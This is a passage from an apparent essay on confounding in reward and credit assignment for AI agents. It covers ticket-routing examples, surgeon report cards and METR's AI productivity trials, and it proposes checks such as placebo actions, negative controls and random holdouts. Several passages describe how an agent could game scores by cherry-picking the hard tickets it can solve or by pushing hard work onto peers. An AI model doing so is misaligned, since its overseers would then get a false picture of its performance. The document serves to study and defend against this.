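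Garvey and Milbourn (2006) found that executives lost 25–45% less pay from bad luck than they gained from good luck. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020) re-examined this and found no such asymmetry, so the evidence that boards pay for luck is stronger than the evidence that they excuse bad luck. Boards may pay for luck partly on purpose, since an oil boom raises what rival companies will offer executives.

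The oil price becomes a confounder, rather than just luck, if executives drill more when it is high. A board that compares years with a lot of drilling to years with little will then credit drilling with profits that came from the high price.

### Relative performance pay and risk adjustment

Relative performance pay removes some of the effect of luck by subtracting the average result of comparable people or agents. If an outage lowers every agent's resolution rate by ten points, the differences between agents stay the same. Training methods that subtract the average result of several attempts at the same prompt work the same way.

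The method fails when the agents have different work. If A and B receive equally many tickets, their average success rate is 62.5%, so A gets +12.5 and B gets −12.5, and the ranking is as wrong as before. It also fails when a shock affects some agents more than others. If an outage again lowers the success rate by ten points, but only on hard tickets, A's overall rate falls by two points and B's by eight. An agent can also gain credit by making its peers do worse, for instance by passing its hard tickets to them.

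Risk adjustment instead subtracts the success rate expected for the kind of task. With expected rates of 87.5% for easy tickets and 37.5% for hard ones, midway between the two agents' rates, A gets −2.5 and B gets +2.5, which is correct. Developers often calculate the expected rates from everyone's pooled records, which here gives 86% and 39%. The scores then shrink to −1.6 and +1.6, because B handles most of the hard tickets and its own results largely determine the expected rate for them. Fixed reference rates avoid this shrinkage.

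With this adjustment, B no longer gains by refusing all the hard tickets. But suppose B resolves 60% of one half of the hard tickets and 20% of the other half, and can tell the two halves apart even though both are recorded only as "hard". By accepting only the first half, B scores 22.5 points above the expected rate on hard tickets without resolving any more of them.

Dranove and colleagues give this as one reason surgeons might avoid sick patients even when a report card adjusts for illness, since a surgeon knows more about a patient than any database does. They give two others. Good and bad surgeons may differ most on difficult cases, so a bad surgeon can look like a good one by taking easy cases. When a surgeon has few cases, a few unlucky deaths can ruin their reputation, so a cautious surgeon avoids patients whose results are hard to predict. This last reason probably applies more to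 the company selling an agent than to the agent.

### Suppose the action does nothing

Several tests can reveal wrongly assigned credit before a company relies on it, and the easiest requires only a calculation. In a comment on *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H suggests assuming that the action has no effect and checking whether the estimation method then gives zero.

For the support agent, the developer can shuffle the recorded results among tickets of the same difficulty. This removes any effect of escalation but keeps the link between difficulty and resolution. Easy tickets are now resolved 81% of the time and hard ones 39%, whatever the agent did. A scheme based on raw averages still gives 43% for escalated tickets and 77% for answered ones, so it fails the check because it penalises an action with no effect by 34 percentage points. A scheme that adjusts for difficulty gives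 escalation zero credit, apart from noise.

Shuffling the results among all the tickets would be a mistake, because it would also break the link between difficulty and resolution, and the raw averages would pass the check.

Passing the test shows only that a scheme handles the confounders the developer included. A scheme could pass and still be confounded by customer anger if the developer left anger out. A scheme that gives every action the same credit would also pass, so the developer should add a known effect, such as ten points for escalation, and check that the scheme recovers it.

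### Add a placebo action

The next test gives the working agent an action that can't affect the outcome, such as adding a tag that neither customers nor specialists see. If the agent tags 90% of easy tickets and 10% of hard ones, 77% of tagged tickets will be resolved, compared with 43% of the others. A scheme fails the test if it credits the tag with the difference. If the scheme is already training the agent, a failure shows up as tagging that increases during each of several runs, since a drift in a single run could be noise.

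The agent has to choose the placebo for the same reasons that it chooses the real action. If a coin flip decided which tickets got the tag, even the raw averages would give the tag no credit, so the test couldn't detect confounding. Similarly, if the agent tags tickets by their length but escalates them by the customer's tone, a pass doesn't show that the credit for escalation is free of confounding. A failure also needs checking, because specialists may have found a way to see the tags, which could then affect outcomes.

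### Check outcomes the action cannot affect

Escalating a ticket today can't change how often the customer wrote in last month. Suppose customers with hard tickets wrote three times on average and those with easy tickets wrote once. If 90% of escalated tickets and 10% of answered tickets are hard, the averages are 2.8 earlier messages for escalated tickets and 1.2 for answered ones. A scheme that estimates an "effect" of 1.6 messages is comparing different kinds of customer. Epidemiologists call an outcome like this a negative control. It is most useful after an adjustment, because any remaining difference points to a confounder that the adjustment missed.

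The control has to depend on the suspected confounder. A customer's account number doesn't, so it would pass under almost any credit assignment scheme. Even with a good control, a pass rules out only the confounders that affect that control, and a failure doesn't measure the error in the credit for resolutions.

Dranove and colleagues used a check of this kind. Report cards on bypass surgery shouldn't change how ill heart attack patients were before they reached hospital. The researchers found no difference between the states in the simple comparison, but in one of the regressions they found a statistically significant relative increase of 3.4% in the earlier costs of patients in New York and Pennsylvania. Some of the worse outcomes there may therefore reflect sicker patients, though the increase seems too small to explain them all.

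### Hold out a random share of cases

To compare A and B fairly, the company can take a random 10% of tickets out of the usual routing and assign each to A or B by coin flip. On those tickets, B will score about 65% and A about 60%. The ordinary scores had A ahead, so they fail this check. The company has to count every ticket for the agent that was offered it, even if the agent refuses it, or selection will bias the comparison again. Neither agent should be able to tell which tickets belong to the test.

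A holdout can also test a whole model. In an A/B test, Cursor gave some users a version of Composer improved by live training and others the old version. Users of the new version kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. This is good evidence about the new version as a whole, but it doesn't show which of the model's habits caused these gains. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which might please users by itself.

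Passing the check doesn't test whether the outcome was well chosen. If the company counts customers who give up as resolved, it does so in both groups, so comparing them won't reveal the problem. A small holdout also can't show what would happen if the company applied the same decision to every ticket and the specialists' queue doubled.

### Compare the records with the experiment

Once the developer has a randomised estimate, it can check estimates from its records against that one, using the same kinds of ticket, the same period and the same outcome. For escalation, the raw records give an effect of −30 points and the experiment gives about +10, so the raw estimate is about 40 points too low. Adjusting for difficulty passes the check if it brings the estimate to about +10.

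Agreement with an experiment means little if the experiment is small. With 50 tickets per action, the experiment's 95% confidence interval would run from about −9 to +29 points, so even an estimate of −5 would fall inside it. The section on randomising actions gives the number of tickets needed. An estimate can also match the experiment because two errors happen to cancel. The result applies only to the action and the agent in the experiment, so the developer should repeat the comparison after retraining. If the developer suspects a hidden confounder but can't run an experiment, sensitivity bounds can show how strong the confounder would have to be to explain the estimated effect.

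### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared programmers' impressions of AI with the results of an experiment. The researchers, from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 experienced programmers to list 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. They then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

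A reward based on the programmers' impressions would therefore have credited the tools with saving time when they had slowed the work down. The result covers tools from the first half of 2025 and programmers who already knew their code very well, so it doesn't show that today's agents slow programmers down.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among programmers who had been in the first trial (interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). But METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one described avoiding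 tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

A trial can miss most of an effect if participants hold back tasks. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on four-fifths of the work and 90% on the other fifth, for an overall saving of 22%. If programmers hold back all the tasks in that fifth, the trial will measure 5%, however carefully it randomises the rest. Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them, which undermines the comparison even among the tasks they submitted.

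*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to allow for the tasks and people missing from the trial. It starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and reaches 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large speedup. The range shows how much the estimate now depends on work that never entered the trial, though the author doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

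People's impressions of how much AI helps them remain much more favourable than the results of either trial. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found a median estimate that AI had made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Part of this gap may be a change in the mix of tasks, since people use AI to quickly build things they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth building. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

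METR is considering using fixed tasks in future trials, so that programmers can't hold any back, and making the trials shorter and better paid. It could also randomise programmers instead of tasks, so that each one uses AI for everything or for nothing. Programmers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part.
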